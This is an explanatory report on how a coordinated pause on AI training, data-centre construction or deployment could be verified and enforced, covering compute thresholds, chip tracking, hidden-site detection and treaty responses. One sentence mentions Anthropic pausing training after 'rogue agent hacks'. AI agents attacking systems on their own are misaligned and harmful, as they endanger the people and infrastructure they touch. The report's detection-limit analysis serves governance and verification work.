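# Enforcing a coordinated pause on AI: halting training, data-centre construction or all use

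## What a pause would stop: training, construction or use

A coordinated pause on artificial intelligence is an agreement among several governments or companies to halt some part of AI development for a time. It could take three main forms. The parties could stop frontier training, meaning training runs that aim to produce models at least as capable as the best that exist. They could stop building the data centres that house AI chips. Or they could stop deployment, meaning any use of a finished model, whether by the public, by firms or inside the company that made it. People who argue about "an AI pause" often have different forms in mind. The distinction matters because the three differ a good deal in how easily anyone could catch a violator and in who would lose money.

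The idea reached a wide public on 22 March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its 31,810 signatories, by the institute's count, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major laboratory stopped. In late 2025 the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, collected more than 134,000 signatures for a ban on superintelligence (AI far better than people at every kind of thinking). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft treaty with the same aim. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a mechanism through which developers and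 governments could together slow or briefly pause frontier work (Quartz, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026), and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called outright for a slower pace. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill for a permanent ban and a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt data-centre construction. World leaders at the United Nations also called for reining in the superintelligence race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their call and asked for practical solutions.

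These people were not all asking for the same thing, and supporters of a pause already disagreed in 2023. That year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI among people who already thought AI dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, reports that the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible or whether it would help. Many had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend that length. Most thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway. Some wanted to save the pause until just before dangerous AI arrived, when researchers would have better models to study. David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) called for bans that an international body could relax for one type of system at a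 time, as experts came to agree that the type was safe. Others wanted a total stop, for decades if possible. Still others opposed any pause, partly because they feared it would hand the lead to China or to careless developers.

The debaters disagreed mostly about when a pause should start and what should end it, and less about its scope. Those who could imagine a successful pause had in mind a ban on frontier models, such as any that took more computation to train than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses would be left alone or regulated. Halting construction or use hardly came up. Even so, Manheim wrote afterwards that his biggest surprise was "how misleading the terms being used were", since many opponents were arguing against something that supporters had not proposed. He had also learned that a non-trivial number of people wanted to go back to before GPT-4. That would presumably have meant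 withdrawing a model already in use, which is a much bigger request than not training the next one.

### Training, running and the chips that do both

A model such as Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to produce more text. Training sets the parameters. A computer gives the model a passage, has it predict the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one), measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. It runs the same procedure but leaves the parameters unchanged.

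The unit for all this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total FLOP in a training run measure its size. A common rule of thumb puts training at six FLOP per parameter per token, and inference at two. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10¹³ tokens = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is in the same range as Scher and colleagues' estimates for two real models, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The best models take much more. A 1,000-token answer from the invented model takes only 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the model would have to write 30 billion such answers before running it used as much computation as training it did. A service that handles a billion questions a day would write that many in a month.

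Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the precision common in training, and a large run gets perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would train the hypothetical model in about 17 days. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 according to Scher and colleagues, would take about 30 years. Since owners mix chips of different makes and ages, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. A cluster with the computing capacity of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents, whatever chips it contains.

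To build an AI data centre, a builder puts chips into servers, often eight to a server, stacks the servers in racks, and connects the racks with links fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one training run. The builder must also install cooling and secure a power supply. A site for 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts, so the grid connection can easily take longer to get than the chips. Once the data centre is running, its owner can use many of the same chips for training one week and inference the next.

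### One company on the day after

Anthropic is a convenient example because it trains frontier models, sells access to them, and plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

If the halt covers frontier training, Anthropic has to stop any training run meant to produce a model as good as the best existing ones, or better. That includes more reinforcement learning on its current best model, if the purpose is to make it more capable. Purposes are hard to inspect, which is one reason why people who draft such rules use a compute threshold, an amount of FLOP above which training is forbidden or needs approval. Anthropic can still sell access to Claude, and its programmers can still use Claude to write code. Staff can train small specialised models and study the existing ones for safety. The chips reserved for the cancelled run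 can serve customers instead, and data-centre construction can continue.

A halt to data-centre construction would stop Anthropic and its suppliers from building new sites or extending old ones, but existing data centres could keep running as before. Anthropic could still start training its next frontier model immediately. However, its total computing capacity would stop growing, so using more chips for training would leave fewer to serve customers. The rule would also have to specify whether owners could replace old chips with newer ones in existing data centres, because that would add capacity without new construction.

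A halt to all deployment would cut off Claude for customers and for Anthropic's own programmers, since use inside the company counts as deployment. The rule as written would still allow training and data-centre construction. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because a model at that stage writes programs and solves problems much as it would for a customer, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as training or use. A government alarmed enough to switch off finished models would probably also ban the training of better ones.

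Few prominent campaigners for a pause have asked for a halt to all use. The 2023 letter explicitly did not call for a pause on AI development in general, and Manheim took it as agreed that current systems would stay in use. Scher and colleagues would also leave existing models running, but would extend controls to inference once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or one that can automate much of AI research. The second condition no longer looks remote. Quartz reported that Anthropic, in its June 2026 post, argued that AI systems were already speeding up AI development in a meaningful way. The case for halting use therefore depends on how dangerous existing models are, whereas the danger of future models can be enough to justify halting training.

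### Three flows of money

Each halt also interrupts a different flow of money. Halting training interrupts spending on the computation, data and staff that go into new models. Halting construction interrupts capital spending on buildings, power equipment, chips and other hardware. Much of this capital spending comes from the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Halting use interrupts income from inference (running models), which customers pay for by subscription or by the token.

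Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents for every dollar of its $16.286 billion revenue, according to EconoTimes' report on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The expense is a total for computing, so it is not the amount that a training halt would save. In the third quarter alone, revenue reached $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

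Forlini puts the plans for future computing at up to $567 billion and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, presumably because they count different things. Even the lower figure is more than eight years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Where Anthropic rents its computing, the rent is a running cost for Anthropic and the income that justifies a new building for its landlord, so a halt that starts with one of these companies will affect the other.

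| What halts | Spending on training | Spending on construction and chips | Income from running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Falls at once | May fall later, if buyers expect to need fewer chips | Continues, but no better models arrive to sell |
| Data-centre construction | Continues within existing capacity | Falls at once, though some chip purchases may go on | Continues, but growth runs into a ceiling |
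| All deployment | Continues only while savings and investors last | Loses most of its purpose without customers | Stops at once |

The direct effects of each kind of pause follow from its definition, but the indirect effects are guesses of varying quality. For instance, whether a training halt would reduce chip orders depends on how many chips buyers want for serving customers and how many for the next large training run. A ban on use would cut off AI companies' income, but that would not necessarily end training soon. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand at Anthropic, enough to pay for about seven years of compute at the first half's rate of spending. That spending will grow and investors would surely react, but a company with that much cash could keep training for some time without any customers.

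### Slowing down, stopping alone, stopping by promise

A pause stops the forbidden activity, while a slowdown lets it continue at a lower rate. The two are easy to confuse, particularly since September 2026, when the four biggest laboratories, in the space of nine hours, endorsed a slowdown, described by Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* as a slower development pace. An inspector can check a halt by finding out whether a run is going on, but checking a slowdown first requires an estimate of how fast development would have gone otherwise, which the companies have every reason to dispute.

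A pause can also be unilateral, with one company or country stopping on its own. Kahn (2026) noted in August 2026, in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks after the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A couple of weeks later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported a partial halt at Anthropic. Neither halt bound a competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarises the usual industry view that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Mowshowitz likewise reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will do most of what it might do to pace development only if the whole industry does the same. Scher and colleagues make a parallel argument about countries. They roughly estimated in 2025 that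 the United States, pausing by itself, might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next contender did. Some participants in the 2023 debate made a respectable case for acting alone, arguing that a laboratory with a clear lead could use it to do safety work without asking anyone's permission, though the laboratory would have to know how big its lead was.

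A pause could be voluntary or required by law. The 2023 letter proposed that laboratories stop voluntarily, in a way that was "public and verifiable", and that governments impose a moratorium if they did not do so quickly. A voluntary pause can start sooner and cover companies in several countries at once, but a company that breaks its promise may lose only its reputation. Companies might not even need to break the promise to keep working. Manheim suspected that a voluntary six-month pause could be a smokescreen, with companies working as before and releasing the results slightly later. He wanted every country to pass a law that would ban, from 2025, training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed.

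OpenAI has since argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must settle the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the industry's proposals of September 2026 combine cooperation among rivals with some regulation. Unlike a promise, a statute can carry fines or prison terms, but a national legislature has little power over laboratories abroad. A coordinated pause by law therefore requires a treaty or matching statutes, and each country needs a way to check whether the others are complying.

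## What makes a pause enforceable

A pause is enforceable if those who might break it expect to lose by doing so. That requires four things, and a weakness in any one can make the pause unenforceable: a rule that outsiders can check, computing capacity that the parties declare or inspectors find, somebody who notices a violation in time, and a response that makes the violation fail.

A pause is easier to enforce if its limits can be measured. A ban on "dangerous AI" would be hard to check because two honest inspectors could disagree about which models are dangerous. A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP is easier to check because the number of chips and the hours they run limit the size of any run. Inspectors also need to know where the chips are and to find a prohibited run before it finishes. Finding it afterwards helps much less, because a trained model is a set of files and its owner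 has probably copied them. Even prompt discovery achieves little if other governments only complain.

Apart from the response to violations, enforcement consists of verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification as the processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Even a government that means to keep its word has a reason to start a secret project as insurance if it cannot see whether its rival is complying.

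### When cheating pays

Suppose a party would gain G by cheating if nobody caught it, and would lose S if somebody did. Let p be the chance that the others catch it in time, meaning early enough that it gets nothing out of the attempt. The expected result of cheating is then

(1 − p) × G − p × S

which is negative whenever

p > G / (G + S)

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 30, in the same unit, cheating stops being worthwhile once p exceeds 10/40, or 25%. If the gain rises to 90 and the loss stays at 30, p has to exceed 90/120, or 75%. The loss would have to rise to 270 to bring the threshold back down to 25%.

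To catch somebody in time, inspectors must find the secret site and do so before the training run ends, so p depends on both. If they have an 80% chance of finding the site, and a 60% chance that a site they find is found before the run ends, p is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. That would deter the party with 10 to gain but not the one with 90.

The formula assumes that a violator weighs the odds rationally and knows how much it would gain by cheating, and with AI the second assumption is doubtful. A government that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner lasting military dominance will set G so high that even a high chance of discovery is unlikely to deter it. No penalty would then be large enough, so the other parties would need to stop the training run itself. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including its own citizens, has little or nothing to gain from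 building it. Scher and colleagues rely on this when they predict that countries will sign once they understand the risks. G therefore depends on leaders' beliefs as well as on the technology, and two leaders can disagree about whether cheating on the same treaty is worthwhile.

Other fields give some idea of what p might be. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, aims for roughly a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). This is a design target, not a measured success rate. At 90%, a penalty of just over a ninth of the gain is enough to deter.

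Chip smuggling is a less encouraging comparison. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI computing, estimated how many AI chips smugglers had taken into China despite US export controls. It had to assume what share of the smuggling comes to light, and chose a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. At 25%, the penalty has to be more than three times the gain to deter smuggling. Even 25% is a generous estimate of p, because it includes smuggling discovered long after the chips had gone. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender once can expose earlier shipments, so detection is easier than interception.

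The scope of a pause changes all three terms. A secret training run could have a large G, because the violator ends up with a model it can copy and keep, and inspectors have to find the run before it finishes. A forbidden data centre earns nothing until it is filled with chips and switched on, so G comes late, and p is probably high because large building sites are hard to miss. Inspectors who find it late can still cut off its power, and the owner loses the cost of the building, which adds to S. If the pause covers all use, each violation may be worth little, but there are far more potential violators, some of whom need only a few chips and a model they have already downloaded. For them p is low, and a court seems unlikely to make S very large for an offence as minor as using a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

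### Keeping track of the chips

Most technical proposals for enforcing AI agreements concentrate on chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that wherever somebody has enough computing capacity to violate the agreement, that capacity must be under control. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the commonest kind of AI chip.) They divide the work into three sub-problems:

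- preventing escape, so that no monitored site breaks the rules;
- preventing untracked acquisition, so that every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored site;
- detecting hidden capacity, so that chips which already exist, and which nobody declared, come under monitoring too.

Koopmanschap and Barten think on-site inspectors, cameras and checks on what the chips are doing can prevent escape. As a last resort, somebody can cut the power to the building. A lower compute threshold makes monitoring more expensive because more sites need watching, but it does not make any one chip harder to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and did not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. These are big omissions, because cutting the power is a reliable last resort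 only while the government that controls the site wants it cut, or at least lets inspectors reach the switch.

Untracked acquisition of chips also looks manageable, because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory used with those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors follow every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored site. If tracking broke down, governments could stop production at a handful of plants. A secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build at present, but secret production becomes more feasible as the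 threshold falls and older types of chip become good enough.

Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They expect such sites to be hard to find, and advances in distributed training may let several small sites do the work of a large one. They add that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research before they are ready, although giving inspectors physical access can often make up for the missing technology.

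The supply chain extends beyond Western and Taiwanese firms. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as a supplier of China's AI computing power, measured by the rated speed of their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip production as well.

The smuggling figures also give some idea of how much chip controls can let through. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing capacity and 3% of the world's. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through a front company. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*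 notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

A pause might prevent smuggling better than these export controls have. Selling the smuggled chips is legal inside China, so the smugglers had to evade only one side's police. Under a pause that China had joined, both governments would be looking for smugglers, and each new chip would have a recorded destination. Still, smugglers got 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 66 clusters of 10,000, past a government that was trying to stop them.

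### Sites that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten expect detecting hidden capacity to be the first sub-problem to become unmanageable as the threshold falls. Inspectors who guard a known site or follow a new chip at least know that it exists. They can find a hidden site only through indirect signs, such as heat, electricity use and gossip. As sites get smaller, these signs get fainter and more innocent buildings look similar.

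| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Data centres at least that large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

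The counts come from a 2023 survey of the industry. Its range for sites above 10 MW is a 70% confidence interval, and it probably misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities. The counts also include only buildings that somebody has labelled as data centres. An inspector searching electricity bills for a steady load of 0.1 MW would have to sort through millions of ordinary commercial customers. Even at 10 MW and above, cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw power just as steadily. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States.

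False alarms become harder to handle as the number of sites grows. Suppose a satellite test wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. Among 1,000 large data centres it would raise about 10 false alarms, which a team of inspectors could visit in a few weeks. Among 30,000 small ones it would raise 300, and among a million ordinary buildings it would raise 10,000. Each visit would also need permission from the host government, which may be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors.

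Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable when nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that. They acknowledge that the evidence for this threshold is thin. It comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses suggest that detection becomes less reliable below about 10 MW, but they are too few to show that nobody could find smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may well do better with unpublished methods.

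Some data centres above 10 MW may also be hard to detect. Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centres, compiled from company announcements, news, building permits and satellite images. Analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a standard Amazon design that has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips get denser and hotter. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, which may make a cluster of a given capacity less conspicuous. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 MW, by Epoch AI's figures. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 8.4 MW.

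The catalogue began with 13 US sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and Koopmanschap and Barten still used that share in July 2026. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The catalogue now lists 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for their computers. It is encouraging that a small non-profit has located perhaps half of the world's AI capacity without inspectors. But its analysts looked for the largest sites first, and the owners of many of those sites had announced them. Detection supposedly gets hard at about 10 MW, but Epoch AI says that even data centres of up to 100 MW could add up to a lot of capacity that it has not found.

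Inspectors can also start from sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. (These figures count H100-equivalents, not physical chips, according to *Largest AI Data Center*.) The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million in China, where the customers are mostly unnamed, and 3.36 million that belong to other owners. Most of this last group are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the likely owners as smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, firms that buy their own chips, and research laboratories.

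Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more work to trace their owners. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, since a million H100-equivalents in one place would be about two-thirds the size of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's ownership figures also don't show which country a chip is in. But Epoch AI estimates that five US companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. If those five declared where all their chips were, inspectors would know the location of most of the world's AI chips before they began searching.

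But if a site's owner is trying to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undeclared clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They consider this the least certain part of their analysis. Inspectors would have to rely more on people and paperwork. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining satellite and infrared images with visits to suspect sites and the records of companies that supply specialised data-centre equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check on researchers as well as chips, including some for finding covert projects, but ranks them only by informal judgement.

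Whistleblowers may offer the best chance of exposing a large secret project. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Others might notice if a few hundred of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town. But a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer records, so this method also becomes less effective as the threshold falls.

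If the controls on new chips hold, the search can end once inspectors have found the undeclared chips that existed when the agreement began, because no new ones could reach hidden sites. Starting early makes the search easier because there are fewer chips to find. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build some once they recognised what was at stake. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, including one subtitled *Building the Pause Button*, have no method for finding hidden capacity.

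### How long a violator needs

Inspectors also need to find a site before the violator has finished there. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to complete the forbidden activity once it starts. For a training run, it is easy to estimate by dividing the computation required by the speed of the cluster. If 10,000 H100s each run at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. They would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days.

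| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 28 minutes | 2 days | 20 days |

These times are rough estimates. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so the true times could be around half as long. But the calculations leave out preparing the data, running smaller experiments and recovering from failures, all of which would add time. Keeping 1.475 million chips busy on a single run would also be much harder than the table suggests.

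A violator willing to spend a year on a training run would need about 80 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, about 8,000 to reach 10²⁶ and about 80,000 to reach 10²⁷. Eighty chips would fit in the 12-metre container, among tens of thousands of similar installations, whereas 8,000 would be close to the size that satellites can pick out. A low threshold is therefore harder to enforce than a high one. The proposals that name a figure forbid runs above thresholds between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, so they require very different amounts of searching.

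The sums also explain why Scher and colleagues, who set their limit at the low end, would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. A cluster that size would need five years to reach the limit. Inspectors would then have plenty of time to check each site, but there would be a huge number of possible sites.

A high threshold becomes less effective over time, because better methods let developers train an equally good model with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years, and a 10,000-chip cluster could train it in under 4 days instead of 290. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation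 needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. That rate is a historical average, and a pause might slow it by leaving researchers less computing capacity for experiments. But if it continued, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to block the same capability, and each cut would make violations harder to find. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods too, though they acknowledge that this is controversial and normally a bad idea.

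A low threshold gives inspectors more time to catch a violation before it becomes dangerous, which is easy to miss in the table. Training a model past 10²⁴ FLOP probably wouldn't be catastrophic, since several existing models are already above that size. A cheat with 10,000 chips would pass that limit in 3 days but need another nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If models become dangerous only around 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors have those nine months to notice. A limit of 10²⁶ would be easier to police, but by the time anybody broke it, the dangerous model might already exist. A government could therefore reasonably prefer a strict limit, even with some undetected violations, to a lax one that everybody obeys.

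A declared site the size of Colossus 2, in the bottom row of the table, could also be used to break a pause openly. If a government expelled the inspectors and ordered the site to start training, everybody would know at once, but the run could be over within days or weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, and that leaving chips in existence may make breakout times too short. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this, partly to preserve the use of existing models, and rely instead on monitoring and the political will to respond quickly.

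### Answering a violation

The options for responding to a violation depend mostly on who committed it. If a company violates the pause in a country whose government supports it, the government can use its ordinary powers to fine the company, prosecute its managers, seize its chips and cut off its power, and the company has a lot to lose. A small state would be harder to deal with, but it probably buys its chips from abroad and needs to trade with the large economies. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could either bring such countries into the agreement or hold back their AI development. The serious objection concerns a violation by the United States or China.

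Most plans start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. Both take time, and sanctions hurt the country that imposes them as well as its target. If a training run on declared chips takes three weeks, sanctions that start to do damage after a year cannot stop it. Sanctions can deter a violator that expects them, but the violator may think that its trading partners will give up on them, or that the finished model will be worth more than the lost trade. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has a mixed record. It has 191 parties and, as Scher and colleagues note, is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, left and acquired them too. North Korea has kept its weapons through years of sanctions, even though its economy is far smaller than that of China or the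 United States.

Export controls on chips restrict the right thing, but they also work slowly, because they limit how many chips a violator can get in future and leave it with the ones it has. By Epoch AI's estimates, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting both legal and smuggled chips. A twentieth of those, about 90,000, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly a month. Controls would hurt a violator more if it needed several generations of new chips to reach its goal, and China's share of the world's AI computing capacity has fallen while the US controls have been in force. Controls would also work much better against China than against the United States, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips and China could not do much harm by refusing to sell the country more.

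That leaves coercion, which could mean sabotage, cyberattacks or military force against a data centre. Scher and colleagues write only that countries could escalate to other means of disrupting or slowing the development of superintelligence. Unlike sanctions, a successful attack might end the training run. But attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and the violator knows that the other side is aware of this. Whether the threat is believable depends on how dangerous leaders think the forbidden model is. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. A president who agreed might risk a war to prevent a superintelligence, but one who thought the model would mostly be good at writing software would not, and the violator might be able to guess which view the president held.

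Read literally, the draft treaty also lets either of its two strongest parties, the United States and China, block a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspect site, usually at short notice) on its own soil. The two countries initially form the Executive Council, which approves these inspections and decides by consensus. It would be hard to get either to sign without some such guarantee. Each could still watch the other with its own satellites and spies, which the draft explicitly supports. But intelligence that a government cannot publish may not persuade its allies to join in sanctions.

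Doubts about the response raise the chance of detection needed to meet the compliance condition. If a violator faces a loss of 30 but believes there is only a one-in-three chance that the others will impose it, S is effectively 10. With a gain of 10, the necessary chance of detection rises from 25% to 50%. With a gain of 90, it rises from 75% to 90%, which is what nuclear inspectors aim for at sites they already know about and well above what Koopmanschap and Barten's findings would justify for hidden ones.

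The most credible threat against a great power may be that the other side will resume its own training. This requires no allies and no act of war, and a government that felt cheated would probably want to do it anyway. The threat would deter a violator that wanted its rival to stay in the pause, but not one that was confident of finishing first, and carrying it out would end the pause. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders having to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If inspectors found a secret run six months before it was due to finish, the honest side would have time to try other responses before resuming its own training.

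## Halting frontier training: the rule and how to check it

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but settled for limiting computation, which inspectors can at least measure. Their draft treaty is detailed enough to try out on awkward cases. It sets three limits on the size of a training run:

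| Limit | What happens above it | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | The run needs an advance report, approval and monitoring | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of a finished model is illegal | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All training is illegal | 2 years |

The times assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed. With 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak speed, two years becomes five.

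Sixteen H100-equivalents is also the most computing capacity anyone could keep outside a monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to bring every larger cluster into a declared facility and register its chips. Machines in different buildings would count as one cluster if a fast link joined them or they worked on the same job.

The chip limit enforces the ban on training new models much better than the limit on improving existing ones. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Somebody with 16 H100s, a cluster too small to be inspected, could pass 10²³ FLOP of further training in about ten weeks. The draft's 1,280 GB memory cap on unmonitored clusters would make this harder for the biggest models.

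Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The developer would first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only methods on an approved list. During the run, the developer would supply copies of the partly trained model on request, and the treaty's technical body could stop the run if the model looked dangerous. That body could also make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medicine, unless the United States or China vetoed them. Even a fairly small run would therefore need a lot of supervision. A French hospital group, for example, would need signatures from two foreign inspectors to train a model for more than a week on 16 H100s.

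### Where to put the ceiling

The draft deliberately sets the ceiling low enough to prohibit repeating the training run for DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was near the state of the art in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues left a safety margin because they do not know at what scale models become dangerous and expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect. Arms control treaties have also set limits below what the parties already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

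Other proposals are looser. Calls in 2023 to stop at GPT-4 implied a ceiling of around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the usual outside estimate for that model. The United States has used 10²⁶ FLOP, but only as a threshold for reporting. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that an executive order required developers to tell the government about larger runs from October 2023 until January 2025. The highest proposed ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft's.

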